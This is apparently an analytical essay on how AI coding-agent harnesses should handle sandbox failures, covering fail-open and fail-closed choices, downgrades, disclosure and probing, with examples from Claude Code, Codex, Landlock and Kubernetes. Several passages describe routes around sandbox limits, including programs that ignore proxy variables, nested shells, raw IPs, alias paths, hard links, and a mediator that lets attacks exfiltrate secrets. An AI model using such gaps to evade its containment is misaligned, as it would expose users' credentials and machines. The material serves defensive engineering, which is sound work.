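On these figures, a fail-open default is better than a fail-closed one, and an optional setting like `failIfUnavailable` is better than either if the ten laptop users turn it on. The users have to turn it on themselves because the harness has no information about the value of a key on the disk. The calculation also assumes that the control fails by accident. If an attacker can cause the failure, p is higher in the runs where the control is missing.

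Anthropic makes a similar judgement about credential masking, which replaces a secret in a file with a placeholder so that commands never see the real value. If the user's pattern for finding the secret matches nothing, Claude Code by default lets sandboxed commands on Linux read the real file. Anthropic considers this suitable where the secret may be absent, in which case L is close to zero. Where the pattern might miss a secret that is present, Anthropic recommends blocking the file.

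### Silent and announced continuation

If a harness continues without telling the user that the control is missing, the user can't weigh p × L against C and has no reason to repair the sandbox, so n keeps growing. Announcing the failure leaves the decision to someone who may know what is on the machine, and who can stop the run, remove the keys, or decide not to open a stranger's repository. The warning partly answers the objection that a harness can't know which other decisions depended on the limit, but it doesn't help in an unattended run, where nobody reads it until the work is over.

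Some software reports only some of the restrictions it fails to enforce. Salaün's sample code prints a message if the kernel has no Landlock, but prints nothing when it drops individual restrictions on an older kernel. The Rust library can report what it enforced to the calling program, but the program's developer has to pass that on to the user.

In versions from February 2026, the command-line agent of the coding tool Cursor displayed a warning when its sandbox was unavailable, according to users in a forum thread named after the message, *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*. One of these users worked in a team whose administrator had turned the sandbox on. Cursor's editor showed no warning, and its sandbox seemed to work. But another user pointed out that the editor might be falling back without displaying a message, so the lack of one did not confirm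 that the sandbox was working.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* stated that if the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code "shows a warning and runs commands without sandboxing". Anthropic's documentation from October and November describes the same fallback without mentioning a warning. Claude Code may still show the warning, but users can no longer rely on the documentation to know that it will.

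*Compare Versions*, a third-party copy of Claude Code's release notes, also records the removal of a startup banner that told users their commands would be sandboxed. Without that banner or a warning, sessions with and without a working sandbox look the same at startup. The `/status` command still shows the sandbox's state, and `/sandbox` lists missing packages, but users have to think to run them.

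### When the other layers depend on the sandbox

The layers argument depends on the remaining layers being as strong as they would be if the sandbox had never existed. Let a be the chance that the model issues a command the sandbox would have stopped, and b the chance that a human reviewer lets it through. Without the sandbox, p = a × b. If a is 1% and b is 10%, p is 0.1%, the figure for the laptop. If the user stopped reviewing commands because the sandbox was supposed to contain them, b is 100%, p rises to 1%, and the expected loss on the laptop rises from $500 to $5,000.

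This isn't an unusual situation, because many people turn a sandbox on in order to see fewer approval prompts.

Claude Code partly avoids the problem by tying its permission prompts to the sandbox. In its auto-allow mode, it skips the prompt only for commands that run inside the sandbox. Commands that can't run there go through the regular permission process, so the prompts should come back if the sandbox doesn't start. Auto-allow was the default for sandboxed commands until version 2.1.324, and users now have to choose it.

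The link doesn't cover permissions that the user granted separately. A rule that allows a command also allows it outside the sandbox, without a prompt. In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code runs most commands without asking, with or without a sandbox. Someone who wrote a broad rule or chose that mode because of the sandbox has neither the sandbox nor the prompts when the sandbox fails to start. When the prompts do return, the user may be someone who turned the sandbox on because they had stopped reading prompts.

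The other layers can fail open as well. Anthropic's release notes (2026) list an option, added on 3 November, that blocks an action if a hook meant to check it fails. Without the option, the action goes ahead. Three days later, Anthropic changed auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. For users who have turned off telemetry or feature flags, Claude Code now asks about or denies any call that Anthropic's server can't check, instead of falling back to a built-in classifier as it did before. Running without a sandbox is easier to defend when a failure in the remaining checks stops the agent.

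## The case for running in a lesser mode and saying so

Suppose a machine can enforce a limit on writes but not one on network access. If the harness refuses to run, the working write limit goes unused. If it runs without telling the user about the gap, the user goes on trusting a network limit that programs can ignore. Running in a lesser mode and telling the user is meant to avoid both problems.

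### Two kinds of downgrade

A downgrade with disclosure can take two forms. In a reduced-protection downgrade, the agent can still do everything it could before, and the harness reports that fewer limits apply. In a reduced-reach downgrade, the harness removes tools until none of those left depend on a limit the sandbox can't enforce. It might remove the web tool or the shell, or let the agent read files but not change them.

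For each declared restriction r, let F(r) be the actions that r forbids, and let D be the actions that the agent's remaining tools can perform. As before, A holds the restrictions known to be absent and U those whose state is unknown. A reduced-reach downgrade succeeds if

D ∩ F(r) = ∅ for every r in A ∪ U.

No remaining tool can do anything that a missing or doubtful restriction should have prevented. The enforcement gap is as large as before, but the agent cannot use it. A reduced-protection downgrade leaves D unchanged, so it fails this test and relies on the report alone.

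| Machine | Reduced protection | Reduced reach |
|---|---|---|
| Full | no downgrade needed | no downgrade needed |
| Bare | shell commands run with no limits, and the harness reports all three as absent | the harness removes the shell and keeps file tools whose own code rejects forbidden paths |
| Mixed | shell commands run under the write limit, and the harness reports the network limit as advisory and the key limit as unknown | the harness removes the shell here too, because a command could use the network or read the keys |

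Like refusing the shell, reduced reach therefore makes no use of the mixed machine's write limit. The agent can edit code but can't run the tests. The user can sometimes get the shell back by removing what a restriction protects. For example, a command can't read login keys that aren't on the machine, however the backend handled the list of paths. The network limit would still need a solution.

Falling back to read-only mode has a similar problem. In Codex's `read-only` mode, as OpenAI describes it, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. A harness can enforce read-only access in its own file tools, but only the operating system can enforce it on shell commands, so a "read-only" shell running without a sandbox can still write files.

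The earlier comparison of expected loss with the cost of stopping extends to reduced reach. If the lesser mode lets the agent do a share s of the work, it costs roughly (1 − s) × C, and the expected loss from the missing control falls to about zero. With s at 40%, the two hypothetical cases come out as follows:

| | Throwaway container | Laptop with production keys |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with full reach | $0.50 | $500 |
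| Reduced reach | $12 | $60 |
| Refuse | $20 | $100 |

Running with reduced reach is better than refusing whenever the agent can still do something useful, and on the laptop it is the best of the three options. For the container user, continuing is better. Disclosure alone doesn't lower the laptop's $500, because that figure already assumes that a person approves every command. It helps only if the user also acts on it, such as by moving the keys.

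### OpenAI's Windows sandbox

The best-documented downgrade in a coding agent is Codex's on Windows, which Wiesen, an engineer on the Codex team, describes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. When Wiesen joined in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users could either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or choose full access, which let Codex run every command without approval or restrictions.

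OpenAI considered three existing Windows mechanisms, two of which also appear in coverage by InfoQ (2026):

- AppContainer isolates apps that know in advance what they need. A coding agent runs whatever shells, package managers and build tools the work calls for.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, cut off from the user's own files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it.
- Mandatory Integrity Control stops less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files. To use it, OpenAI would have had to label the project folder as low-trust, and then every low-trust process on the machine could have written there.

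OpenAI's engineers therefore built their own sandbox, and at first they wanted it to work without administrator rights. This prototype, the "unelevated" sandbox, has a real write limit. Windows identifies users and groups by security identifiers (SIDs), and a program can create a SID that belongs to no actual user. Codex created one and gave it write access to the project folder and any other folders the user had listed. It denied that SID write access to the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders inside the project. Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows check every write twice:

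1. The user's own account must have permission to write there.
2. At least one SID on the token's restricted list must have permission too. The list contains Everyone, the current login session and the SID that Codex created.

Network access was harder to restrict because adding rules to Windows Firewall generally requires administrator rights. Codex changed each command's environment instead. It pointed the proxy variables at a dead address, made Git's SSH connections fail immediately, and placed dummy versions of `ssh` and `scp` ahead of the real ones in the search path. Common tools then failed to connect, and the user had to approve anything that needed the internet. But a program could ignore the variables, avoid the search path or open a connection directly. Wiesen calls the protection "only advisory" and points out that many harmless programs would bypass it unintentionally.

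OpenAI had made a stronger claim to users on an older page, which stated that the experimental Windows sandbox "disables outbound network access" and then described the same proxy variables and dummy programs.

OpenAI's redesign dropped the goal of avoiding administrator rights. A firewall rule can match a user or a program, but not the extra SID in a restricted token. A rule for `python.exe` would have blocked the user's own Python programs, and a rule for the user would have blocked everything that person ran. The "elevated" sandbox therefore runs commands under separate Windows accounts. With an administrator's consent, its setup step creates an offline account and an online account, and adds firewall rules that block all outbound traffic from the offline one. A helper program then runs under the chosen account, applies the restricted token and starts the command.

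The new accounts couldn't read the user's folders, so the setup also grants them read access to a list of common locations. Wiesen describes this list as best-effort. Missing a folder is safe because a command just fails to read it, and the user can grant access for that session. But a missing firewall rule would let traffic out, so the setup validates existing rules.

Codex still uses the unelevated sandbox as a fallback when the stronger setup fails. According to OpenAI's user guide, *Windows*, that can happen because someone declined the administrator prompt, or because a company's policy forbids new local accounts or firewall changes. An entry headed "Codex switched me to the unelevated sandbox" explains that Codex couldn't finish the stronger setup, that the file boundaries still apply, and that network isolation is weaker. The guide calls this a useful fallback but not the preferred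 long-term configuration for a company.

This is a reduced-protection downgrade, and the disclosure is only partly adequate. It gives the cause and names the weakened limit, but "weaker" could mean many things. Few users will understand from the guide's more exact phrase, "environment-level offline controls", that a program can ignore the limit. The guide's general description of the Windows sandbox also says that it prevents network access without the user's approval, without mentioning an exception for the weaker mode.

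Codex's warning about shared folders is more helpful. It lists the folders that Everyone can write to, and the guide says that the sandbox can't fully protect them and explains how to correct their permissions. These folders pass the second check because Everyone is on the token's restricted list.

Codex's unelevated backend refuses read restrictions that it can't enforce, according to OpenAI, but it accepts a policy of no network access even though programs can ignore it. Applying the same rule to the network as to files would make the fallback refuse Codex's own default policy. People whose employers block the stronger setup would then have the choice Windows users had in September 2025, between approving every action and giving Codex full access. The strongest argument for running with reduced protection is that, for these people, an enforced write limit with an advisory network limit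 is a real improvement on full access.

An organisation may prefer to refuse to run in a lesser mode. Codex gained MXC as a third Windows option in August 2026, and Navigara's listing for that month mentions a setting, `allowed_sandbox_implementations`, that covers the elevated and unelevated backends. An administrator can apparently use it to rule out the weaker one.

### Startup warnings on Linux

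Codex on Linux warns the user at startup if bubblewrap is missing or can't create namespaces. If it is missing, the user loses nothing as long as Codex's built-in copy can create them. If bubblewrap can't create namespaces, as on the bare machine, the sandbox won't work. Codex shows this second warning at startup "instead of waiting for a runtime sandbox failure", according to OpenAI's notes on the Linux sandbox. A good warning would make clear which problem the user has.

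To decide whether to show the namespace warning, Codex runs a test before any command, according to OpenAI's notes on the central library. It starts bubblewrap with a new user namespace, a new network namespace and a minimal file mount, then checks the output for known errors. An error that isn't on its list could go unreported until a command fails. Codex skips the warning if the user has chosen `danger-full-access`, because that policy includes no sandbox.

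Users can choose to run Codex with Landlock by setting `use_legacy_landlock`, but only for policies that Landlock can enforce in full. In the early-2026 version that skipped the read-only mounts, OpenAI instead had Codex continue automatically with Landlock alone.

If bubblewrap still fails after the user has loaded a security profile for it, OpenAI's guide offers a command that turns off Ubuntu's restriction for the whole machine. That may get the sandbox working again, but it also lets every other program create these namespaces. A warning that suggests the command should mention this side effect.

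### Credential masking that falls back to denial

Claude Code's credential masking is a small example of reducing what a command can reach. When a sandboxed command sends a masked credential's placeholder to an allowed host, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real value. This lets GitHub's command-line tool log in without ever holding the real token.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code blocks access instead of masking if the masking rule names a folder or uses a wildcard, or if the file is over 8 MiB or not encoded as UTF-8. On macOS it blocks every file that the user asked it to mask. The user loses some function, because the tool can no longer log in with that file, but the secret stays hidden.

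A misconfigured proxy has a similar effect. The proxy has to decrypt outgoing requests to insert the real value. If the user hasn't turned on decryption, the server receives the placeholder and rejects the login, and nothing leaks. The disclosure is not as good as the fallback, because the user sees a failed login and has to think of running `claude doctor`, a diagnostic command, to find the explanation.

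The fallback is also easier to undo than an explicit `deny` rule. If an administrator's settings include a `deny` rule for a credential file, developers can't turn off file isolation. A masking rule that has fallen back to denial doesn't stop them from doing so, so Anthropic advises administrators to write `deny` for anything Claude Code can't mask.

### Kubernetes' recursive read-only mounts

Kubernetes offers refusal and downgrade as values of a single setting, and reports what happened. The setting, introduced in version 1.30, addresses a gap in the read-only restriction on Linux mounts. A container that mounts `/mnt` as read-only may still be able to write to another file system attached beneath it, such as a network drive at `/mnt/my-nfs-server` (Kubernetes, 2024).

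The `recursiveReadOnly` setting closes the hole on machines with Linux 5.12 or later and suitable container software. Kubernetes lists it as stable since version 1.33, with three values. A pod, in the table, is a group of containers that run together:

| Value | Machine supports it | Machine doesn't support it | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Disabled` (default) | attached file systems may stay writable | the same | `Disabled` |
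| `IfPossible` | everything under the mount is read-only | the pod runs, and attached file systems may stay writable | `Enabled` or `Disabled` |
| `Enabled` | everything under the mount is read-only | the pod fails with an error | `Enabled` if the pod runs |

Kubernetes never reports `IfPossible` as the status. It must resolve that request to one of the two outcomes, so anyone who checks the status learns which one took effect. The design document, *KEP-3857*, lists a "false sense of security" among the risks and gives the status field as the remedy. It also states that the feature is still not secure by default, for the sake of compatibility, and offers no remedy for that.

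The status can be wrong after a downgrade. If an administrator downgrades the cluster's central server to a version that predates the setting, the server drops the setting and the mounts become writable, even where the user asked for `Enabled`. If the administrator instead downgrades the program that runs pods on each machine, that program ignores the setting and stops updating the status. The design document makes users responsible for running matching versions.

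A status field also helps only if someone reads it. Under `Enabled`, an unsupported machine produces an error event. Under `IfPossible`, a mount that isn't fully read-only still meets the service's stated objective, so a fallback raises no alarm. A harness that copied this design would need to notify the user as well as record the state.

### What a disclosure should contain

An honest disclosure has to cover which restriction is missing, why, since when, who was told, and whether the harness corrected the model's prompt. On the mixed machine, with invented times, it could look like this:

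| | Network limit | Login-key limit |
|---|---|---|
| State | advisory: programs that ignore the proxy settings can connect | unknown |
| Reason | the machine has no network namespace | the backend accepted the paths but confirmed nothing |
| Since | start of session, 09:02 | start of session, 09:02 |
| Told | the user, in the terminal, 09:02 | the user, in the terminal, 09:02 |
| Model's prompt | "You have no network access" removed at 09:02 | "Login keys are hidden" removed at 09:02 |

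The reported state should distinguish absent, advisory and unknown limits, and name the parts of the agent affected. It should also cover limits that depend on the missing one. For example, Claude Code lets a user turn off file isolation and keep network isolation. Anthropic warns that if commands also run without approval, one could write to a shell startup file or to Claude Code's own settings and widen its access on the next run. A notice that only file isolation is off would therefore understate the risk to network isolation. Anthropic doesn't let a repository's own settings file turn off file isolation, which prevents a stranger's project from weakening its own sandbox.

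The reason matters because the fix depends on it. On Windows, a user who declined the administrator prompt can try again. Windows error 1385 usually means that Codex created the sandbox accounts but company policy stops them from starting commands, so the user needs help from the IT department.

OpenAI notes that a working Windows sandbox can stop working after someone moves the project or changes permissions or Windows policies. If a check passed at 09:00 and failed at 14:00, the sandbox could have stopped enforcing the restriction at any time in between. The disclosure should give both times so that the user can review all five hours of commands that may have run without protection, not just the latest one.

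A record of who was told will show when the notice reached only a log, which is a common failure. Joshi warns that people never learn of events reported only in a log, and proposes one plain notice per event, with its figures taken from the record the harness acted on. A colleague who reviews the agent's changes the next day won't see a message in the terminal, so the harness should attach the disclosure to the results too.

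The model needs accurate information as well. Joshi requires every factual claim in the prompt, including claims about the sandbox and the network, to be true for that session, because the model acts on them. In one of Joshi's examples, the model reads in the prompt that there is no sandbox and in a tool description that commands run in one. It can then misread an "operation not permitted" error as a sign that the machine is broken. The requirement is hard to meet, and Joshi's own harness failed it when its prompt included instructions to use two tools missing from the tool list.

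When a harness corrects the prompt for the mixed machine, it should remove the false statement "you have no network access" but can keep the order "Do not use the network", which is still valid. If a limit disappears during a session, editing the start of the prompt makes the provider process and bill for the whole conversation again, because providers reuse earlier work only while the beginning is identical. The harness can avoid this by appending a note about the change, as Joshi suggests for other changing facts. When it later summarises a long conversation, it should rewrite the note from the current state, because a summary could lose or garble it.

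### Approval in place of a missing limit

A person's approval can partly replace a restriction that the machine can't enforce. On the mixed machine, the harness could ask for approval before every shell command and run its own file tools without asking.

A harness running in a lesser mode has to change its approval rules. Otherwise, a harness that skips approval for sandboxed commands would keep skipping it after losing the network limit, because the commands still run in a partial sandbox. Codex's `untrusted` policy would suit the lesser mode. According to OpenAI, Codex under this policy automatically runs only read operations that it knows to be safe, and asks before running commands that can change something or start other programs.

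The request is a good place for disclosure, since the person reads it while deciding. Claude Code titles such requests "Bash command (unsandboxed)". Joshi requires the harness to put its own warning before the model's description, because a model can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command.

Even so, approval is weaker than the limit it replaces. A network namespace blocks a connection whichever program attempts it. A person who approves `npm test` would have to read the tests and every package they load to know whether any of them connects to the internet. Approval works much better for a `curl` command that shows the address. Approval is also slow, and Wiesen says OpenAI built the Windows sandbox partly because approving nearly everything was tedious.

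Codex can send approval requests to its reviewer agent instead of a person, which saves the user's time. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. But like a person, the reviewer agent has to judge a command before it runs.

### Runs that nobody is watching

In an overnight run, an approval request may never be answered. Under Joshi's rule, the harness in an unwatched run must immediately refuse anything that would need approval and state that nobody is there to give it. The harness decides whether each turn is watched, where a turn is the work between a message and the agent handing back control. A turn counts as watched only if a person's message started it, so a scheduled task doesn't qualify just because someone typed in the same chat that afternoon. Joshi labels this rule "Believed", not "Tested", although Crewroom passed the matching item in Joshi's assessment.

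Existing products support parts of the rule. In Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode, the harness denies the model's requests to retry a command outside the sandbox. For automated jobs, OpenAI suggests settings under which Codex can only read files and never asks for approval. Codex can also reject some kinds of approval request automatically and still show others to the user.

Even with approval requests turned off, the harness has to work out which commands need approval after the downgrade. Suppose Codex runs overnight in the unelevated Windows sandbox with approvals set to `never`. A test that opens its own network connection would run, because Codex treats it as an ordinary sandboxed command and has no request to refuse. If Codex instead required approval for every shell command when the network limit was missing, it would refuse to run the test.

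Applied this way, the rule removes most of the difference between the two kinds of downgrade. With nobody there to give approval, an agent in a reduced-protection mode that requires it loses the shell, just as it would under reduced reach. On the mixed machine, the agent could still edit code overnight with the built-in tools and leave a patch marked as untested. Joshi acknowledges that people have to redesign automated jobs so they can finish without asking anyone.

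People usually do that by writing allow rules in advance. A rule written while the sandbox worked is poor evidence that its author would accept the same command without the sandbox. Claude Code nevertheless lets a matching allow rule approve an unsandboxed retry. Under Joshi's narrower proposal, a standing permission to leave the sandbox covers only commands that are byte-for-byte identical to the approved one.

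## Whether a harness can tell what is enforced

A harness has to sort its declared restrictions into those in force, those known to be absent and those whose state is unknown before it can refuse, continue or downgrade. It can do some of this without help from another machine. The available checks, from weakest to strongest, are to read the settings, look for the programs it needs, query the kernel for supported features, read the status a backend returns after applying a policy, and attempt a forbidden action.

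All of these are better evidence that a restriction is missing than that it works. For example, the harness can conclude from settings that turn the sandbox off that there is no sandbox, but settings that turn it on show only that somebody declared one.

### Settings, programs and kernel features

Claude Code's `/sandbox` panel shows the combined settings from the user's, the project's and the administrator's files. Reading them can reveal a gap in the policy, such as commands listed under `excludedCommands`, which run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

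When it starts, Claude Code also looks for the programs its sandbox needs. On Linux these include bubblewrap and `socat`, which relays network traffic to the sandbox's proxy. An optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. Under version 2 of the Windows Subsystem for Linux, a command that launches a Windows program such as `cmd.exe` passes the request to the Windows host over one of these sockets. Without the filter, a sandboxed command can therefore start Windows programs on the host, and a harness that checked only for bubblewrap would not detect this gap.

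The bare machine passes the program check because bubblewrap is installed. On Ubuntu, a kernel setting hints at whether the operating system will block bubblewrap. If the setting is 0 or doesn't exist, the restriction isn't active. If it is 1, bubblewrap needs its own security profile. The setting stays at 1 after the user loads that profile, so a harness that treated 1 as proof of failure would report a working sandbox as absent.

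A program can query the kernel for its Landlock version number. Salaün's sample code distinguishes the error for a kernel without Landlock from the error for a kernel that has Landlock but disables it. This distinction is useful when the harness tells the user what it cannot enforce, because the user needs a different kernel in the first case and a configuration change in the second.

The Landlock version number shows which restrictions the kernel could apply. Version 10, for example, can restrict UDP as well as TCP. An old copy of the Landlock library can limit which of these a program is able to use. According to Landlock's documentation, the Rust library uses the highest version that both it and the kernel support, so a program with an old copy may be unable to restrict UDP even on a new kernel.

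Landlock's *lib.rs*, the main documentation for the Rust library, discourages comparing version numbers because their detailed differences are hard to track. A harness can instead use the library's `HardRequirement` option, which returns an error if a required restriction is unavailable.

A kernel has the same features before and after the harness applies a policy, so checking for those features can't show whether any particular command is running under the policy.

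### Status reports after enforcement

A backend can report what happened when it applied the policy. In Landlock's *RulesetStatus*, the developers define three results:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `FullyEnforced` | every requested restriction is in force |
| `PartiallyEnforced` | some are in force, under the best-effort approach |
| `NotEnforced` | the system doesn't support Landlock, or lacks some of the requested features |

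Landlock's *RestrictionStatus* lists the other information that the library returns with this status. One field records whether the kernel has set `no_new_privs`, which stops a process from gaining rights by launching a privileged program. No field identifies the missing restrictions, so a harness that receives `PartiallyEnforced` can detect a gap but can't yet report accurately what is missing. To find out, it could mark the restrictions as required one at a time and note which of them produce errors.

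`FullyEnforced` is also easy to misread, because it covers what the harness requested and not what the user declared. Let S be the restrictions that the harness requested from the backend. The status reports whether

S ⊆ E,

but the gap is R − E, and S may omit part of R. Suppose a harness translates "no network access" into a request to block TCP connections. On Linux 6.7 the kernel can do that, so the library returns `FullyEnforced`, and a command can still send data over UDP.

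The status may not apply to the process that runs the model's commands, either. By default, Landlock restricts the thread that makes the call and anything that thread starts later. If a harness applies the policy in one thread and launches the model's commands from another that already existed, those commands run without its restrictions. Version 8 added an option that covers every thread in the process, but on older kernels the library silently drops it unless the program marks it as required. A harness can avoid the problem by applying the policy inside the new process before it runs the command.

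Files that are already open are another exception. The kernel checks permission to read or write when a program opens a file, not each time it uses the file afterwards. A command that inherits an open file from the harness may therefore be able to read it even if the new policy denies access.

Landlock's developers recommend checking for `FullyEnforced` during testing, on a kernel that supports every requested feature. In ordinary use, they want applications to check only for errors and, optionally, to tell users what is missing. That is reasonable for an application like a photo viewer, but a harness that fails closed needs to check for `FullyEnforced` on each user's machine, because a test on the developer's kernel doesn't show what the user's kernel can enforce.

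### Attempting the forbidden action

A probe tests the effect of a restriction directly. Here is what each check would find on the three example machines:

| Check | Full | Bare | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | three limits declared | three limits declared | three limits declared |
| Programs | present | present | present |
| Kernel features | namespaces supported | namespaces supported, but a setting suggests they are blocked | no network namespace |
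| Backend status | success | error | success for the write limit, no word on the login keys |
| Probes | all three actions fail | the sandbox doesn't start, and without it all three actions succeed | the write fails, a direct connection succeeds, and an attempt to read a key tests the unknown limit |

The harness can only get evidence about whether the mixed machine's login keys are protected by running a probe. It can put a dummy file in the protected folder and try to read it, which avoids risking a real key.

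Better checks raise d, the share of gaps that a harness detects. Suppose, as before, that 10% of attempted runs start with a gap. Of every 100 gaps, suppose 20 come from missing programs, 50 from a backend that returns an error, 20 from failures that only a probe would find, and 10 from routes that nobody tests. A fail-closed harness that only checks for missing programs would let 8% of attempted runs go ahead with a gap. That would fall to 3% if it also read the backend's status, and to 1% if it also ran probes. The numbers are invented, but they show why a fail-closed rule would stop few of the runs with gaps if the harness only checked for missing programs.

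Probes can produce false passes. If `curl` isn't installed or the Wi-Fi is off, an attempt to connect fails even if the sandbox doesn't block it. Running the same command outside the sandbox helps to detect this, because the command should succeed there and fail only inside.

Asking the model to run the probe adds another source of error, because the model may decline. If it doesn't attempt the action, the protected file stays untouched and a tester may wrongly conclude that the sandbox blocked the attempt. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) used 23 basic tests of agent security controls, delivered most of the sandbox tests as prompts, and observed that variation in the model's behaviour produced inconsistent security outcomes. Gore's hardened harness reached an adjusted score of 100%, but Gore designed the tests to show whether a control works at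 the most basic level, so the score doesn't measure how strong the controls are.

Anthropic's instructions for testing Claude Code's sandbox also rely on the model to run the probes, which can lead to the opposite error, where a working sandbox looks broken. If a probe fails, the model may ask to retry it outside the sandbox, and the user has to decline because the retry would succeed. A harness can avoid both problems by running a fixed command itself, through the same code that launches the model's commands, with retries turned off.

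### Boundary-Bench's pre-flight probes

*Permission Denied*, published in August 2026, describes a more careful procedure. Its software, Boundary-Bench, adds operating-system restrictions to Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, to measure how the restrictions affect coding agents' success and monetary cost. Under the strictest policy, network traffic must pass through a proxy with a fixed list of allowed domains. Most system folders are read-only, and the agent runs as an ordinary user who can't regain administrator rights.

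Before the agent starts, Boundary-Bench runs three types of probe in each sandbox:

| Probe | What it attempts | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | each operation that the policy forbids | a restriction that never took effect |
| Adversarial | bypasses, such as a nested shell, a raw IP address, another port or a child process | a restriction that covers only the obvious route |
| Enablement | operations that the policy permits | a restriction that blocks too much, or a sandbox in which nothing works |

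The enablement probes are easy to overlook. A sandbox with a broken network connection would pass every direct network probe, since all its connections fail, but it would fail an enablement probe to an allowed domain. In a benchmark, these probes also prevent the agent from losing marks because of a faulty machine.

If a required probe fails, Boundary-Bench discards the sandbox, records an infrastructure error and starts again with a fresh one. It also stops if it can't set up a restriction. The probes run outside the task's time limit, and Boundary-Bench confirms that it has removed their temporary files before the agent begins. The main comparison needed 6,408 restricted runs (twelve agents, 89 tasks, two restricted policies and three valid runs of each), which is too many to check by hand.

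Discarding a sandbox that fails a probe works well with rented cloud machines, because the next one may pass. The bare machine would fail the same probe every time, so after finding the gap, the harness still has to choose between refusing, continuing and downgrading.

The procedure also tests only the restrictions that the developers configured. Their strictest policy lets the agent read any file that ordinary permissions allow, because they wanted to prevent tampering, not to keep files secret. If a harness copied the probes unchanged, they would not show whether login keys are hidden. The developers state that they measured the burden their restrictions impose, not how well the restrictions work as security.

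### What a passed probe leaves open

If the sandbox blocks every probe of a declared restriction, the harness knows only that those particular actions were blocked for one process at one moment. The restriction is in force only if the sandbox blocks every action it forbids, for every process the policy covers, throughout the session. The harness can therefore prove a gap from a single forbidden action that succeeds, but it can't rule out gaps by counting blocked attempts.

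The actions in F(r) but not in B(r) are untested routes. Joshi gives a list of things to try for each path that a sandbox is supposed to hide:

- read it, rename it, and rename its parent folder;
- move a file into it from elsewhere, and create something at that path;
- make a symbolic link, a hard link and a socket.

Eight attempts on each of ten protected paths makes 80 attempts. Joshi measured an overhead of tens of milliseconds for each sandboxed command, so a harness could run them all in a few seconds. The list covers only the routes that somebody has thought of. Joshi also warns that a hard link made before the sandbox started can still give access to a hidden file.

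Later changes can make a passed probe out of date. If a user edits the lists of permitted folders during a Claude Code session, the next sandboxed command runs under the new lists, but the probe at the start of the session tested the old ones. Landlock restrictions are more stable because a thread can add them but never remove them. However, they apply only to that thread and its descendants, not to the next command the harness launches separately. A harness should repeat its probes after any policy change and after resuming a session, since the machine may be different.

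A blocked shell command also doesn't show whether hooks, tool servers or the harness's own file tools are restricted, since these may run outside the sandbox. Each needs a separate probe that runs through it. Commands on the `excludedCommands` list are a particular danger because a harmless test command won't match the list and will run inside the sandbox, while `docker compose` may run outside it.

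### Kubernetes network policies

A Kubernetes cluster can accept a network restriction without enforcing it. The restriction is written as a NetworkPolicy, an object that lists the connections a group of pods may make or receive. The central server stores the object, but a separate network plugin has to enforce it. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a policy has no effect if nothing in the cluster implements it. Kubernetes' networking overview adds that such clusters still have the interface for creating policies.

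A developer can run into this with a standard installation of minikube, a tool for running a small Kubernetes cluster. minikube's *Network Policy* states that such an installation doesn't support network policies. Someone testing an agent there could successfully create a "deny all" policy, and the agent would still have full network access.

Kubernetes' *KEP-2943* (2021) proposed a status field in which network plugins could report whether they had properly parsed a policy and its features. The field reached an early test version in Kubernetes 1.24, but the group responsible for networking then decided not to go ahead, and developers removed it in version 1.28. It would have helped users find unsupported features, but parsing a policy correctly doesn't prove that the plugin blocks the traffic.

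The proposal's example of an unsupported feature was `endPort`, which lets a rule cover a range of ports. A plugin that doesn't support it applies the rule to the first port only. Kubernetes' example policy allows ports 32000 to 32768, so such a plugin would allow one port instead of 769. This error makes the policy stricter, so a direct probe would pass, and only an enablement probe to one of the other ports would reveal the mistake.

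Even when the plugin works correctly, a pod created before the plugin has processed a new policy may start unprotected, and the Kubernetes API offers no way to tell exactly when processing finishes. Once it finishes, new pods are isolated from the moment they start, but the rules that permit connections may take effect slightly later, so a new pod might have no network access at first.

Kubernetes suggests using a setup container, which runs before the main one, to wait until permitted destinations are reachable. A harness could likewise wait until a permitted destination is reachable and a forbidden one is not. It should do this before the agent starts, because whether a new policy closes existing connections depends on the network plugin. If the policy leaves them open, a probe that opens a new connection could fail while an older connection still carries data.

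A "deny all" policy is guaranteed to block only TCP, UDP and SCTP, and a pod can always exchange traffic with the machine it runs on. The harness therefore shouldn't report that an agent in such a pod has no network access, even if every probe to an outside address fails.

Kubernetes' developers have a tool that tests policies by their effects. It applies a policy to a standard set of pods and shows which connections get through (Kubernetes, 2021). The tool exposed a bug in the OVN Kubernetes plugin, in which certain policies kept traffic blocked even after someone had deleted every policy. Checking the declared policies could not have revealed the bug, because there were none left to check.

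### Refusals that never reach the sandbox

A harness may also block a probe itself, before it reaches the sandbox. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, studied a coding agent in a container without network access. In some set-ups, the harness checked each tool call and refused direct web requests or writes to protected paths without sending them to the container. These refusals could be labelled "sandbox" even though the container had not blocked anything.

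A harness that tests itself could mistake its own rules for sandbox enforcement. Suppose a harness on a machine with no sandbox has a rule against writing to `~/.ssh`. If it tests the restriction by using its file-writing tool on that path, the rule rejects the write and the harness records a pass, even though a script that writes to the same folder would succeed.

Singh and Srinivasa tested the container itself with writes through an alias, a different path to the protected file. The path looked harmless, so the harness let the call through to the container. A probe can do the same. The harness should also record which layer refused each action. Joshi requires every refusal to name its source so that the model doesn't have to guess, and the same record would show whether a probe had reached the sandbox.

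Singh and Srinivasa gave each run a new fake secret, compared the protected files before and after, and recorded what arrived at two local web servers. They used this evidence, rather than refusal messages, to decide whether an attack had worked. In their two main experiments, with 110 and 300 runs, they compared five combinations of controls.

Singh and Srinivasa observed no harm from attacks when they used the container alone, but it also blocked legitimate uploads. The agent completed 6 of 8 harmless runs in the first experiment and 12 of 24 in the second. They then added a mediator, a part of the harness outside the container that sends approved requests. The uploads worked again, but so did attacks that put the secret into a request to an approved address. A network probe inside the container would still have shown that direct access was blocked, because the mediator sent the requests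 from outside.

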